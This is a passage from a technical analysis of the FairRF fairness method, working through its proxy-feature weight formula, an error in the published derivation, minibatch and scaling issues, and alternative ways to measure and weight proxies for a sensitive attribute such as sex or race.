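If $\lambda_j$ is positive, the second condition makes $u_j$ zero, and the first gives $\lambda_j = (-v-R_j)/(2\beta)$. If $\lambda_j$ is zero, the first condition gives $u_j = v + R_j$. This can't be negative, so $R_j$ is at least $-v$. Both cases fit into one formula:

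$$\lambda_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{-v-R_j}{2\beta}\right)$$

The number $-v$ is a cut-off. Features with a penalty above it get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far below it they are. Since the weights sum to one, the distances below the cut-off must add up to $2\beta$:

$$\sum_j \max(0,\ -v-R_j) = 2\beta$$

This is like pouring an amount $2\beta$ of water into a tank whose floor has steps at the heights $R_j$. The surface settles at height $-v$, and each feature's weight is the fraction of the water above its step. When $\beta$ is small, the water covers only the lowest step, so that feature gets all the weight. As $\beta$ grows, the water covers more steps and the weights become nearly equal.

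To find the surface, sort the penalties from smallest to largest and guess that the $m$ smallest ones get positive weight. The cut-off would then be

$$-v = \frac{2\beta + (\text{sum of the } m \text{ smallest penalties})}{m}$$

The guess is right if the cut-off lies above the $m$-th penalty and no higher than the next one. Otherwise, we try another $m$.

For example, three proxies might have penalties of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, with $\beta = 0.5$. If all three get positive weight, the cut-off is $(1 + 0.42)/3 = 0.473$. This is above the largest penalty, 0.30, so all three do get positive weight. The first weight is $(0.473 - 0.02)/1 = 0.45$, and the others are 0.37 and 0.17.

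For $\beta = 0.1$, the same guess gives a cut-off of $(0.2+0.42)/3 = 0.207$, which is below 0.30, so the third feature drops out. With two features the cut-off is $(0.2 + 0.12)/2 = 0.16$, and the weights are $0.14/0.2 = 0.7$ and $0.06/0.2 = 0.3$. For $\beta = 0.02$ the second feature drops out too.

| $\beta$ | Cut-off | Weights | Weighted penalty $\sum_j\lambda_j R_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.140 |
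| 0.5 | 0.473 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.044 |
| 0.02 | 0.060 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.020 |

The third feature enters once $\beta$ exceeds 0.24 and the second once it exceeds 0.04. When all $K$ features have positive weight, the formula simplifies to

$$\lambda_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\bar{R}-R_j}{2\beta}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average penalty. Each feature starts from an equal share and gains or loses according to whether its penalty is below or above average.

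The weighted penalty in the last column of the table drops from 0.140 to 0.020 even though no predictions have changed. A falling penalty during training may therefore reflect only a change in the weights, with no improvement in the model. Recording each $R_j$ separately avoids this confusion.

The same calculation is common elsewhere in machine learning. In *Projection onto the probability simplex*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013) gave a short proof, also from the KKT conditions, that the sorting method finds the nearest point to a given list of numbers among all lists of non-negative weights that sum to one. FairRF's weight step is this problem with $-R_j/(2\beta)$ as the given numbers. They describe the solution geometrically as sliding all the numbers along a line by the same distance until the positive ones sum to one. For $\beta = 0.1$ the numbers are −0.1, −0.5 and −1.5. Sliding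 them up by 0.8 gives 0.7, 0.3 and −0.7, and the negative one is set to zero. The solution is unique. Sorting takes most of the computing time, which is negligible for three proxies.

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) uses this projection to turn a neural network's raw scores into probabilities, some of them exactly zero. The more common softmax function gives every option a positive probability. In FairRF, an exact zero means that the model is not penalised for using that feature until the next weight step, so the feature's covariance with the predictions can grow. The feature regains weight only if its penalty later falls below the cut-off, perhaps because the predictions changed for other reasons.

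### A missing η

The published weight step doesn't quite minimise the objective. In the objective, $\eta$ multiplies the penalties but not the sum of squared weights, so with the model fixed, the part that depends on the weights is $\eta\sum_j\lambda_j R_j + \beta\sum_j\lambda_j^2$. Zhao and colleagues drop the $\eta$ when they derive the weight formula, which makes the weights more unequal than the weights that minimise the objective whenever $\eta$ is below 1.

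With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the three-feature example gives:

| Weights | Values | $\eta\sum_j\lambda_j R_j + \beta\sum_j\lambda_j^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.2087 |
| Published formula | 0.45, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.2170 |
| Exact minimum | 0.37, 0.35, 0.29 | 0.2068 |

Here the published formula gives a higher objective than equal weights did. If every feature keeps some weight, this happens on the first weight step for any $\eta$ below 0.5, unless the penalties are all equal. Zhao and colleagues used $\eta$ values of 0.3 and 0.4.

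The slip is easy to repair. If $\eta$ also multiplies the sum of squares, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \eta\left(\sum_j\lambda_j R_j + \beta\sum_j\lambda_j^2\right)$$

and the published formula minimises it exactly. The algorithm stays as it was. This version also separates the two settings more cleanly, because changing $\eta$ affects the weights only through its effect on the predictions. The alternative is to keep the original objective and use $\eta R_j$ in the weight formula, in which case raising $\eta$ also concentrates the weights. A developer who copies a value of $\beta$ from the paper should keep the published formula, since that is the one the value goes with.

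### What taking turns guarantees

When both steps use the repaired objective and the full training data, a model step that finds the best parameters for the current weights can't raise the objective, because keeping the old parameters was an option. The same holds for the weight step. Since the objective never rises and can't go below zero, its value converges. *Data-Driven Variational Basis Learning Beyond Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for a different problem with the same structure. To show that the solution itself approaches a critical point (one where no small change gives a first-order improvement), the paper also assumes that the solutions stay within a bounded region, each step is exact, and the objective satisfies a technical regularity condition.

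FairRF meets only part of this, because its weight step is exact but its model step takes several gradient steps on a neural network, which don't find the best parameters. Small enough gradient steps on the full data still usually lower the objective, though near zero covariance the abrupt reversal described earlier can make them overshoot.

Updating the weights and the model in turn is not guaranteed to reach the objective's lowest possible value. One reason is that a neural network's loss has many local minima. But the problem remains with simpler classifiers, because the objective multiplies each weight by a penalty that depends on the model. The monograph *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) illustrates this with the function $x \cdot y$, which is linear in either variable when the other is fixed but is not convex in both together. Alternating methods stop at any point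 where each part is optimal given the other. There may be several such points, and the starting position determines which one the method reaches.

Feature weights alone can produce several stopping points. Suppose two proxies each have a penalty of 0.20 at zero weight, and the model step reduces each penalty by 0.01 for every tenth of the total weight that the feature receives. At equal weights, both penalties are 0.15. If random variation early in training leaves the weights at 0.55 and 0.45, the penalties become 0.145 and 0.155. With $\beta = 0.02$, the next three weight steps raise the first feature's weight to 0.63, 0.81 and then 1. If the variation had gone the other way, the second feature would have received all the weight.

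With $\beta = 0.5$, the first feature's weight would instead go from 0.55 to 0.505 and then to 0.5005. In this example, small differences in weight grow when $\beta$ is below 0.05, because a feature with slightly more weight gets a slightly smaller penalty and then still more weight. A larger $\beta$ makes the weights more equal and the result less dependent on the starting point.

### Small batches

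Developers train neural networks on small random batches of the data because calculating each gradient on the whole training set would be slow. This works well for the classification loss because the gradient from a random batch is right on average, so the errors cancel over many steps.

The penalty $R_j$ lacks this property because of the absolute value. If a feature is unrelated to the predictions, its covariance with them in a batch will still be slightly positive or negative by chance, and the absolute value makes both count as positive. For a standardised feature and predictions with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average penalty would be about 0.04 in batches of 64, 0.01 in batches of 1,024, and 0.002 on the 22,611 training records from Adult. The model can reduce the part of the penalty that is due to chance by making its predictions vary less. A batch of one person always has zero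 covariance if the means come from the batch itself, so its penalty is zero.

Researchers have found similar problems in penalties that use group labels. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that calculating its unfairness penalty from a sample gives a biased estimate of the true value, and corrects the bias by using batches of random size. According to *Dr. FERMI* (2023), a fairness algorithm designed for the full dataset doesn't converge when run unchanged on small batches, and may produce an unfair model.

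*A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) tested how much batch size matters. It trained logistic regression (a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the inputs) on Adult with four fairness penalties and batch sizes from 1 to 64. With batches of one, the three penalties from earlier work did no better than a naive baseline. The fourth penalty, introduced in the paper with a proof of convergence for small batches, nearly matched its full-data results with batches of four. The experiment shows that small batches can make a fairness penalty much less effective, but not how much they would affect FairRF, because it did not test FairRF or a covariance with proxies.

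In FairRF, noise in $R_j$ also affects the weights. In the three-feature example with $\beta = 0.1$, suppose one batch of 64 gives penalties of 0.07 and 0.05 for the first two features instead of 0.02 and 0.10. Errors of 0.05 are typical for that batch size. The weights change from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.45 and 0.55, so the second feature now has the larger weight.

Zhao and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify whether $R_j$ in the weight step comes from a batch or from the whole training set. The whole set is the better choice, because it requires only one pass of predictions per round and no gradients. A developer can also use this pass to correct the model step, by recording the sign of each full-data covariance and keeping it, along with the full-data feature means, fixed for the next few batches. The penalty is then an ordinary average over people, so its batch gradients are correct on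 average. The signs need frequent updating once a covariance is close to zero, or the model will overshoot.

### Units, sample size and the spread parameter

The weights depend on the features' units because the penalties do. Suppose the first feature in the example is an applicant's time at the current address. Converting it from years to months raises its penalty from 0.02 to 0.24. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights change from 0.70, 0.30 and 0 to 0.15, 0.85 and 0, although the data contain the same information. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation prevents this. The developer can rescale only the copy of each feature used in the penalty and leave the model's inputs unchanged.

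Categorical features, such as relationship and marital status among the Adult proxies, need more care. If a developer codes the categories as 1, 2, 3 and so on, the covariance depends on an arbitrary order. Using a separate yes-or-no column for each category avoids this, but if every column gets its own weight, a feature with six categories starts with six times the weight of a numerical one. The developer can keep one weight per feature by adding up the penalties of its columns before the weight step. This total tends to grow with the number of columns, so dividing it by that number may be fairer.

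Even with standardised features, the effect of $\beta$ depends on the size of the data set. The published $R_j$ is a sum over people, so it grows with their number, while $\beta\sum_j\lambda_j^2$ does not. If the three penalties in the example are averages, the corresponding sums over Adult's 22,611 training records are about 452, 2,261 and 6,783. The second feature gets weight only if its penalty exceeds the first feature's by less than $2\beta$, so a spread parameter of 0.5 has no effect and all the weight goes to the first feature. To recover the weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.17, $\beta$ would have to be about 11,300.

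A similar mistake can change the effective penalty strength $\eta$. The classification loss and the penalty are both sums, so averaging both leaves the meaning of $\eta$ unchanged. But common software averages the loss by default, and a developer who combines an averaged loss with a summed penalty in effect multiplies $\eta$ by the number of people in the batch.

The weights depend only on the ratio of the penalties to $\beta$, so they can also drift while $\beta$ stays the same. If training cuts all three penalties by 80%, to 0.004, 0.02 and 0.06, the weights at $\beta = 0.1$ become 0.45, 0.37 and 0.17, the same as the original penalties gave at $\beta = 0.5$. The weights therefore become more equal when training succeeds in reducing the penalties, and also when the predictions become less confident overall. To avoid this, a developer could set $\beta$ as a multiple of the current average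 penalty.

It is unclear whether Zhao and colleagues used sums or averages in their experiments, but sums are hard to reconcile with their settings. With sums, the weights would almost always be 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest, and changing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.8 would make hardly any difference, whereas they report that it does.

Averages over standardised features fit better, but not perfectly. A probability has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so no averaged penalty could exceed 0.5. With three proxies and $\beta$ above 0.5, every feature would always have some weight. For more typical penalties of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.15, the weights would be 0.39, 0.33 and 0.27 at $\beta = 0.5$, and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30 at $\beta = 1$. Weights this close to equal should give nearly the same model as fixed equal weights, but Zhao and colleagues found a clear difference between the two. They may have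 averaged the penalties without standardising the features, which would leave some penalties well above 0.5.

### The published settings

Zhao and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\beta$ by trying a grid of values and comparing the results on the validation set. They report these settings:

| Data set | Classifier | $\eta$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Neural network | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.3 | 0.8 |
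| LSAC | Neural network | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Adult | Linear model | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adult | Support vector machine | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The neural network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. Zhao and colleagues trained it with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at an initial learning rate of 0.001.

They also varied both settings on Adult with the neural network, using 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 for $\eta$ and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for $\beta$. Raising $\eta$ made the predictions fairer, but beyond some point accuracy dropped sharply. The model generally needed a larger $\eta$ to become fair when $\beta$ was small, and accuracy fell faster as $\eta$ rose when $\beta$ was large.

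They attribute the first pattern to a small $\beta$ letting the weights concentrate on a few features, so that much of the penalty may fall on features that have little to do with discrimination. This is likely because the weight formula favours the features with the smallest penalties. In the three-feature example at $\beta = 0.02$, raising $\eta$ increases the penalty on a covariance that is already 0.02 and adds none to the covariance of 0.30. With a large $\beta$, every proxy gets a substantial share of the penalty, including those that contribute most to the predictions, so accuracy falls.

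The study varies both settings only by a factor of two, and the value of $\beta$ used for LSAC lies outside the range tested. In the three-feature example, raising $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.8 changes the weights only from 0.48, 0.38 and 0.13 to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. A developer with new data would do better to try values of $\beta$ that differ by factors of ten and look at the weights each one produces. The useful range runs from the value at which a second feature first gets weight to the value at which all the weights are nearly equal. The developer can find this range from the pre-trained model's penalties before fairness training begins.

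## What the learned weights mean and how to check them

Zhao and colleagues describe FairRF's feature weights as importance weights, and they want features strongly linked to the sensitive attribute $S$ to get large weights. The weight step can't ensure this because it uses only the penalties $R_j$, which are computed from the features' values and the model's predictions, without $S$.

Suppose one developer wants a model of the Adult income data to be fair by sex, and another wants it to be fair by race. If they list the same proxy features, FairRF does the same calculations for both, so it returns the same weights. But the features aren't equally relevant to the two goals. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) measured how relevant each feature is using mutual information, which is zero for unrelated variables and higher the more one reveals about the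 other. Relationship status scores 0.271 for sex and 0.017 for race, while native country scores 0.002 for sex and 0.094 for race.

The weight depends on how closely the predictions already follow the feature. The feature with the smallest penalty gets the largest weight, so a high weight means that penalising the feature adds little to the loss.

The training labels largely decide which features are cheap. FairRF first trains the model on the classification loss alone. If the model is a logistic regression and this training reaches the minimum, the errors $y_i-\hat{y}_i$ have zero covariance with every input, and therefore

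$$R_j = \left|\sum_i (x_{ij}-\mu_j)(\hat{y}_i-\mu_{\hat{y}})\right| = \left|\sum_i (x_{ij}-\mu_j)(y_i-\mu_y)\right|$$

The first weight step then ranks the features by their covariance with the label, with the smallest covariance ranked highest. This is only approximately true for a neural network, and in later rounds the ranking also reflects the penalty's effect on the predictions.

### A soft minimum of the penalties

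Another way to see what the weights do is to remove them from the problem. For any set of penalties, the weight step finds the smallest value of

$$M(R) = \min_{\lambda}\left(\sum_j\lambda_j R_j + \beta\sum_j\lambda_j^2\right)$$

Minimising over the weights and the model together is the same as training the model on $\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \eta M(R)$, provided that $\eta$ multiplies both terms as in the repaired objective. The sum of squared weights is at least $1/K$, which gives

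$$\min_j R_j \;\le\; M(R) - \frac{\beta}{K} \;\le\; \text{average of the } R_j$$

Apart from a constant, the penalty applied to the model lies between the smallest and the average of its individual penalties. A small $\beta$ moves it towards the smallest, which makes $M$ a "soft minimum". *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (2018) gives the general theory for the soft maximum, which is the mirror image. The derivative of such a function with respect to each entry is that entry's weight.

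A soft minimum rewards a model for decorrelating one proxy thoroughly, even if it neglects the others. Compare two models with three proxies each, at $\beta = 0.1$:

| Penalties | Average | Soft minimum, $M - \beta/K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The model in the second row ranks higher under equal weights, but the model in the first row ranks higher under FairRF, although that model's predictions follow two of the three proxies three times as closely as the other's do.

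Irrelevant features in the candidate set make this worse. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026), a method for planning trajectories, uses the same kind of soft minimum and gives a rule for when weights become zero. In FairRF's notation, if $k$ features tie for the smallest penalty, any feature whose penalty is at least $2\beta/k$ higher gets zero weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, a strong proxy with a penalty of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.25 alongside one feature with zero penalty, but a weight of zero alongside two. A developer who adds a harmless-looking column as a precaution can therefore remove the penalty on the strong proxy.

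### The published weights

Zhao and colleagues published some learned weights next to each feature's correlation with the label and with $S$. These four show the extremes. The last column is not from their paper. It multiplies the two correlations:

| Data set | Feature | Correlation with label | Correlation with $S$ | Learned weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Relation | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.24 |
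| Adult | Age | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | Duration | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| COMPAS | Score | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.08 |

Correlation with the label explains the weights in all four rows, since the two features with large weights are only weakly correlated with the label and the two with zero weight are strongly correlated with it. Relevance to $S$ does not explain the weights on Adult, where Relation is the most relevant feature but has zero weight. Age has more than half of the total weight, although its correlation with sex is the weakest of the Adult features listed. On COMPAS, the weights do rank the features by their correlation with race, but Duration's correlation is only 0.03 stronger than Score's.

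The product is a rough measure of how much of the gap between groups passes through a feature. If the predictions were linked to $S$ only through one feature, their correlation with $S$ would be the feature's correlation with $S$ times its correlation with the predictions. Here the label stands in for the predictions. By this measure, the two features with zero weight matter far more than the two with large weights. Duration, which has a large weight, has the strongest link to race, but if the predictions are barely correlated with it, weakening that correlation further gains little.

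The sizes of the weights are harder to explain than their order. With standardised features and averaged penalties, the correlations with the label imply initial penalties of about 0.18 for Relation and 0.04 for Age. At the published Adult setting of $\beta = 0.5$, the two features' weights would differ by about 0.14, not 0.51. This is another sign that the experiments used a different scale.

The weights also undermine the theoretical argument for FairRF. That argument limits the correlation between the predictions and $S$, but it assumes that training has decorrelated the predictions from the strongest proxy, which on Adult is Relation. If training decorrelated them only from Age, the limit would rise from 0.81 to 0.999 and would barely constrain the correlation in practice.

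Training can still change a feature's covariance when that feature's weight is zero. In the Adult candidate set, marital status overlaps heavily with relationship status, because husbands and wives are married, so any penalty on marital status also acts on relationship status. How much protection this gives depends on the overlap, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

Zhao and colleagues are right that they had no other information for setting the weights. The problem extends well beyond FairRF, because no rule that uses only features, labels and predictions can distinguish a proxy for sex from a proxy for race, or from a column unrelated to either. The minimising update helps preserve accuracy, which is a reasonable aim, but when a feature can be penalised with little loss of accuracy, this is often because it contributes little to the gap. The features that contribute most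 to the gap are linked to both $S$ and the label, and the update tends to give them little weight.

Part of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "proxy". Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates a proxy's capacity (how well it reveals the sensitive attribute) from its use (whether it influences the predictions). $R_j$ is closer to a measure of use, so capacity has to be measured separately. Even as a measure of use it is loose, because predictions can vary with a feature without using it.

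### Measuring relevance with some group labels

A developer needs only a few hundred group labels to catch an error as large as the one on Adult. With 400 labelled people, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.07 for a correlation of 0.58 and ±0.10 for one of 0.05, so the sample would easily show that relationship status is the stronger proxy. The labels might come from a lender's self-test or from applicants who volunteered them, though volunteers may not be typical.

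US lenders already do something like this. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how financial institutions test for discrimination. Many firms start by asking whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then check whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. One interviewee described sorting features into three lists. Red features are banned from models, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Lenders use these reviews to decide whether a feature may enter a model, but a developer could use the same information to decide how heavily to penalise it.

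FairRF gave no weight to relationship status in the Adult data. A single number per feature can hide where the information is, so Weerts and colleagues also counted the men and women in each category of that column. The husbands are 19,715 men and 1 woman, and the wives are 2,328 women and 3 men. The split is much more even among people living outside a family, with 6,713 men and 5,870 women. The column therefore identifies sex almost perfectly for nearly half the people in the data but is a weak guide to the sex of many others. Weerts and colleagues argue that a court applying EU law would almost certainly treat "husband" and "wife" as inextricably linked to sex. Treating people worse on such a basis counts as direct discrimination, which a firm generally can't justify by business need.

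Some regulators have considered a check that also involves the outcome. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a 2023 draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator, under which an insurer fits a model with and without the protected attribute and compares the coefficients. If adding the attribute changes a feature's coefficient, the feature was probably acting as a proxy for the attribute. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores.

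For the imaginary lender, the coefficient on district would fall to zero if district predicted repayment only because of group. If a factory closure in the south had hurt both groups equally, the coefficient would stay the same and the gap in approval rates would remain. The check is therefore more useful for deciding whether a feature's predictive value is legitimate than for finding the features that produce a demographic parity gap.

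Where nobody has labels, firms and regulators often estimate them. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the racial make-up of a surname with that of a neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and an applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.1% of all group B members and 0.4% of all group A members. The estimated probability that the applicant belongs to group B is

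$$\frac{0.6\times 0.1}{0.6\times 0.1 + 0.4\times 0.4} = 0.27$$

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, study audits that treat each person's most likely race as their true race. Each estimated group is a mixture of the real groups, so the differences between them shrink. If the lender guessed group correctly for 85% of applicants in each group, and its errors were unrelated to approval, the real gap of 18 percentage points would appear as 12.6. But using North Carolina voter records with self-reported race, linked to car insurance premiums by zip code, they found that the errors varied with a neighbourhood's racial composition and economic conditions and remained correlated with prices. The estimated disparity can therefore be too large or too small.

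Only the proxies' relative strengths matter for choosing feature weights. If BISG's errors were unrelated to the features, they would shrink every correlation by the same factor and leave the ranking intact. But BISG uses the address, so its estimates are bound to correlate with postcode and other features tied to location. A developer who ranks proxies by their correlation with BISG estimates will overrate those features compared with, say, marital status.

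### The distributional proxy test

Correlation describes an average relationship, so it can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only some people. Sharma proposed the distributional proxy test in November 2026 to find such features. The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten bins with equal numbers of people, and calculates the group's share in each. For a categorical feature, each category is a region. The test flags the feature as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold $T$.

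A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes unequally. If a group is half the population, a region with a 95% share has raised the odds of membership from 1 to 19. If the group is 3% of the population, the same share means that the odds have risen by a factor of 614. Sharma instead fixes the factor, $B$, and calculates the share that corresponds to it for a group that makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the population:

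$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

| Group's share of the population, $\pi$ | Threshold $T$ for $B=19$ | Factor needed to reach a fixed 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 614 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 76 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 4.75 |

The developer chooses $B$, and Sharma suggests doing so by looking at the factors for features that experts have already accepted even though they differ between groups, such as credit scores. The developer also chooses the size of the regions. Smaller regions reveal smaller pockets but produce more false alarms, because the highest of many noisy shares is likely to be an overestimate, so Sharma recommends comparing a lower confidence bound with the threshold.

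Correlation misses a pocket of group members in the middle of a feature's range because the pocket barely changes the group's average value. Sharma simulated 10,000 people, 20% of them group members, and concentrated the members in the tenth of the range just below the centre. In the strongest version, members made up about 96% of the people in that region. The test measured a highest share of 0.91, but the correlation between the feature and group membership was 0.02. In another simulation, 1% of people had a revealing yes-or-no value. The test measured a highest share of 0.92, and the correlation was 0.19.

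The test would also usually have missed the features in three simulations where Sharma set the strongest region exactly at the threshold of 0.826. The measured shares averaged 0.74, 0.78 and 0.81, all below the threshold.

On Adult with $B = 19$, the test flags three feature values as proxies for sex: "husband" for men, and "wife" and work in private household service for women. It doesn't flag age, nor does it flag "married, living with spouse", since that value raises the odds of being male by a factor of only about 4. For race, the test flags several countries of origin. Mutual information ranks "United States" above all of these as an indicator of Asian or Pacific Islander origin because so many people in the dataset were born there, even though only 1% of them belong to that group.

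This test shouldn't simply replace correlation when a developer sets FairRF's weights. The imaginary lender's district raises the odds of belonging to group A by a factor of 4, far below the test's threshold of 19, yet it produced an 18-point gap in approval rates. A region containing 1% of applicants might trigger the test but can move the overall approval rates only slightly. The test detects what US law calls disparate treatment, where a feature stands in for the protected characteristic, while a demographic parity gap depends on broad, moderate links to that characteristic. The test is more useful for showing where the covariance penalty will fail, and therefore which regions need their own yes-or-no column.

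Estimated labels lower the measured shares. If the estimates average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members, a region with a true share of 0.95 has a measured share of $0.95\times 0.9 + 0.05\times 0.1 = 0.86$. Sharma lowers the threshold by the same calculation. This adjustment works only if the estimation errors are unrelated to the feature, so it fails for zip codes when the estimates come from BISG.

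### Adjusting a feature instead of removing it

For features that fail the test, Sharma's feature adjuster adds a correction to each person's value, which a separate model calculates from the person's other features. This model learns to lower the highest group share in any region while keeping the corrections small. Because the highest share changes abruptly, training uses a soft maximum instead. Training therefore focuses on the most revealing region, whereas FairRF puts most of its weight on the smallest penalty. The adjuster needs group labels, or estimates of them, only during training.

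In simulations, the adjuster reduced the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every feature that had failed the test passed it afterwards. Sharma measured the effect on predictive performance with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Where the original feature was a strong predictor, adding the adjusted version to the model raised the AUC by 68% to 90% as much as adding the original did.

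Sharma also tried the method on 2018 census data from California, where the task is again to predict an income above $50,000. People who chose "some other race" are 11.7% of the data but 29% of those without a high-school diploma:

| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| With random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
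| Adjusted by a neural network | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjusted feature keeps about three quarters of the gain and reveals much less than the original, while random noise destroys most of the gain and hides little. But education is a weak proxy here. Sharma used $B = 3$, which puts the threshold at 0.28. At $B = 19$ the threshold would be 0.72, and the test would not have flagged education. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the adjuster works on a strong proxy in real data.

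The method's design is also flawed because a flexible enough final model could recover a feature's original value. The correction depends only on the other features, which the model also receives, so the model could compute the correction and subtract it. The adjuster stops a feature from revealing the group by itself, but the full set of inputs contains as much information about the group as before.

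Upstart, the lender that employs Sharma, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Lenders benefit from a test that lets them keep more features and a tool that lets them keep the rest, so independent replication would be valuable. Replication is easier because the data sets are public.

### Features that reveal the group only together

All these checks examine one feature at a time. Weerts and colleagues distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that reveal the group in combination. They give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Suppose 400 applicants include 100 people who attended it:

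| | Attended, men | Attended, women | Others, men | Others, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicants | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Younger applicants | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

An applicant who attended the school has a 70% chance of being a man, and age alone does not predict sex. Neither feature comes near the 95% threshold. But every older applicant who attended the school is a man, and a neural network given both features can use the combination to infer sex.

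To measure how much the features reveal in combination, the natural way is to train a second classifier that predicts $S$ from all the inputs. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this for several data sets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. The AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for sex on Adult and 0.69 for race on COMPAS. Adult's features therefore reveal sex far better than the correlation of 0.58 for relationship status might suggest.

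Ceccon and colleagues then tested why this matters by corrupting the training labels. When they changed 20% of the high-earning women in Adult to low earners, the equal opportunity gap of a logistic regression grew from 0.08 to 0.21. On COMPAS, even changing every positive label in the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference. A model can learn a bias against a group only if its inputs can be used to distinguish that group. Removing the features most correlated with $S$, one after another, also weakened the effect of the corrupted labels on Adult.

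Weerts and colleagues advise running this check with the same type of classifier as the final model, so that it can find any combinations of features the final model could use. They also warn that searching many combinations and subgroups will turn up some that look revealing by chance.

The second classifier can do more than measure. Let $s(x)$ be the true probability that a person with inputs $x$ belongs to group A. The predictions depend only on $x$, so

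$$\text{cov}(S,\hat{y}) = \text{cov}(s(x),\hat{y})$$

A developer who knew $s(x)$ could penalise its covariance with the predictions. This would give exactly the same penalty as using group labels, with no feature weights to learn. In practice, the developer would estimate $s(x)$ from a sample with group labels and use the estimate on the rest of the training data.

The estimate of each person's group has to remain a probability, not be replaced by a single best guess. In the counterexample from Generali Lince and colleagues, the adjusted predictions have zero covariance with the best guess, but their covariance with the probability is 0.0125, exactly the value implied by the remaining gap of 0.05 between two equally large groups.

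The equation also requires accurate probabilities, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee because it depends only on how the classifier ranks people. A few hundred labels are enough to rank a handful of proxies but may be too few to estimate $s(x)$ well from dozens of features. It is safer to use so few labels to choose fixed feature weights, or to set the starting estimates $\lambda_j^0$ in the modified weight formula, so that a strong proxy such as relationship status keeps a substantial share of the penalty.

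## Other rules for setting the feature weights

FairRF's minimising update can leave the strongest proxy without any direct penalty, as it did with relationship status on Adult. The simplest way to prevent this is to fix every weight at $1/K$ before training and skip the weight step, so there is no spread parameter to choose.

Zhao and colleagues tried equal weights with the same proxies. On Adult, switching from learned to equal weights reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.066 to 0.057, probably because relationship status then received a third of the penalty. But it also increased the equal opportunity gap from 0.025 to 0.065 and reduced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.822. On COMPAS, equal weights were worse than learned ones on all three measures.

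Equal weights make sense for a short list of proxies that the developer trusts about equally, but they work badly for long lists. For example, adding nine irrelevant features to one strong proxy cuts the strong proxy's share of the penalty to a tenth.

Experts can set unequal weights instead, although Zhao and colleagues warn that accurate values are hard to get. Published statistics sometimes help. Suppose a national survey reports that a share $a$ of men and a share $b$ of women have some yes-or-no feature. If the two groups are equally large, the feature's correlation with sex is

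$$\rho = \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{m(1-m)}}, \qquad m = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

For the imaginary lender's district, shares of 80% and 20% give 0.6. The developer can calculate this without knowing any applicant's group, but the result will be inaccurate if applicants differ from the surveyed population.

Correlations are the obvious choice of weights, but they count overlapping proxies twice. Let $\hat{S}$ be the best prediction of $S$ from a weighted sum of the standardised proxies, with coefficients $b_j$. The covariance of $\hat{S}$ with the model's predictions is the same weighted sum of the proxies' covariances, so with each $R_j$ averaged over people,

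$$|\text{cov}(\hat{S},\hat{y})| = \Big|\sum_j b_j\,\text{cov}(x_j,\hat{y})\Big| \le \sum_j |b_j|\,R_j$$

If the feature weights are proportional to $|b_j|$, the total penalty is an upper bound (up to a constant) on the link between the predictions and $S$ that runs through the proxies. This gives the weights a definite meaning, which FairRF's learned weights lack.

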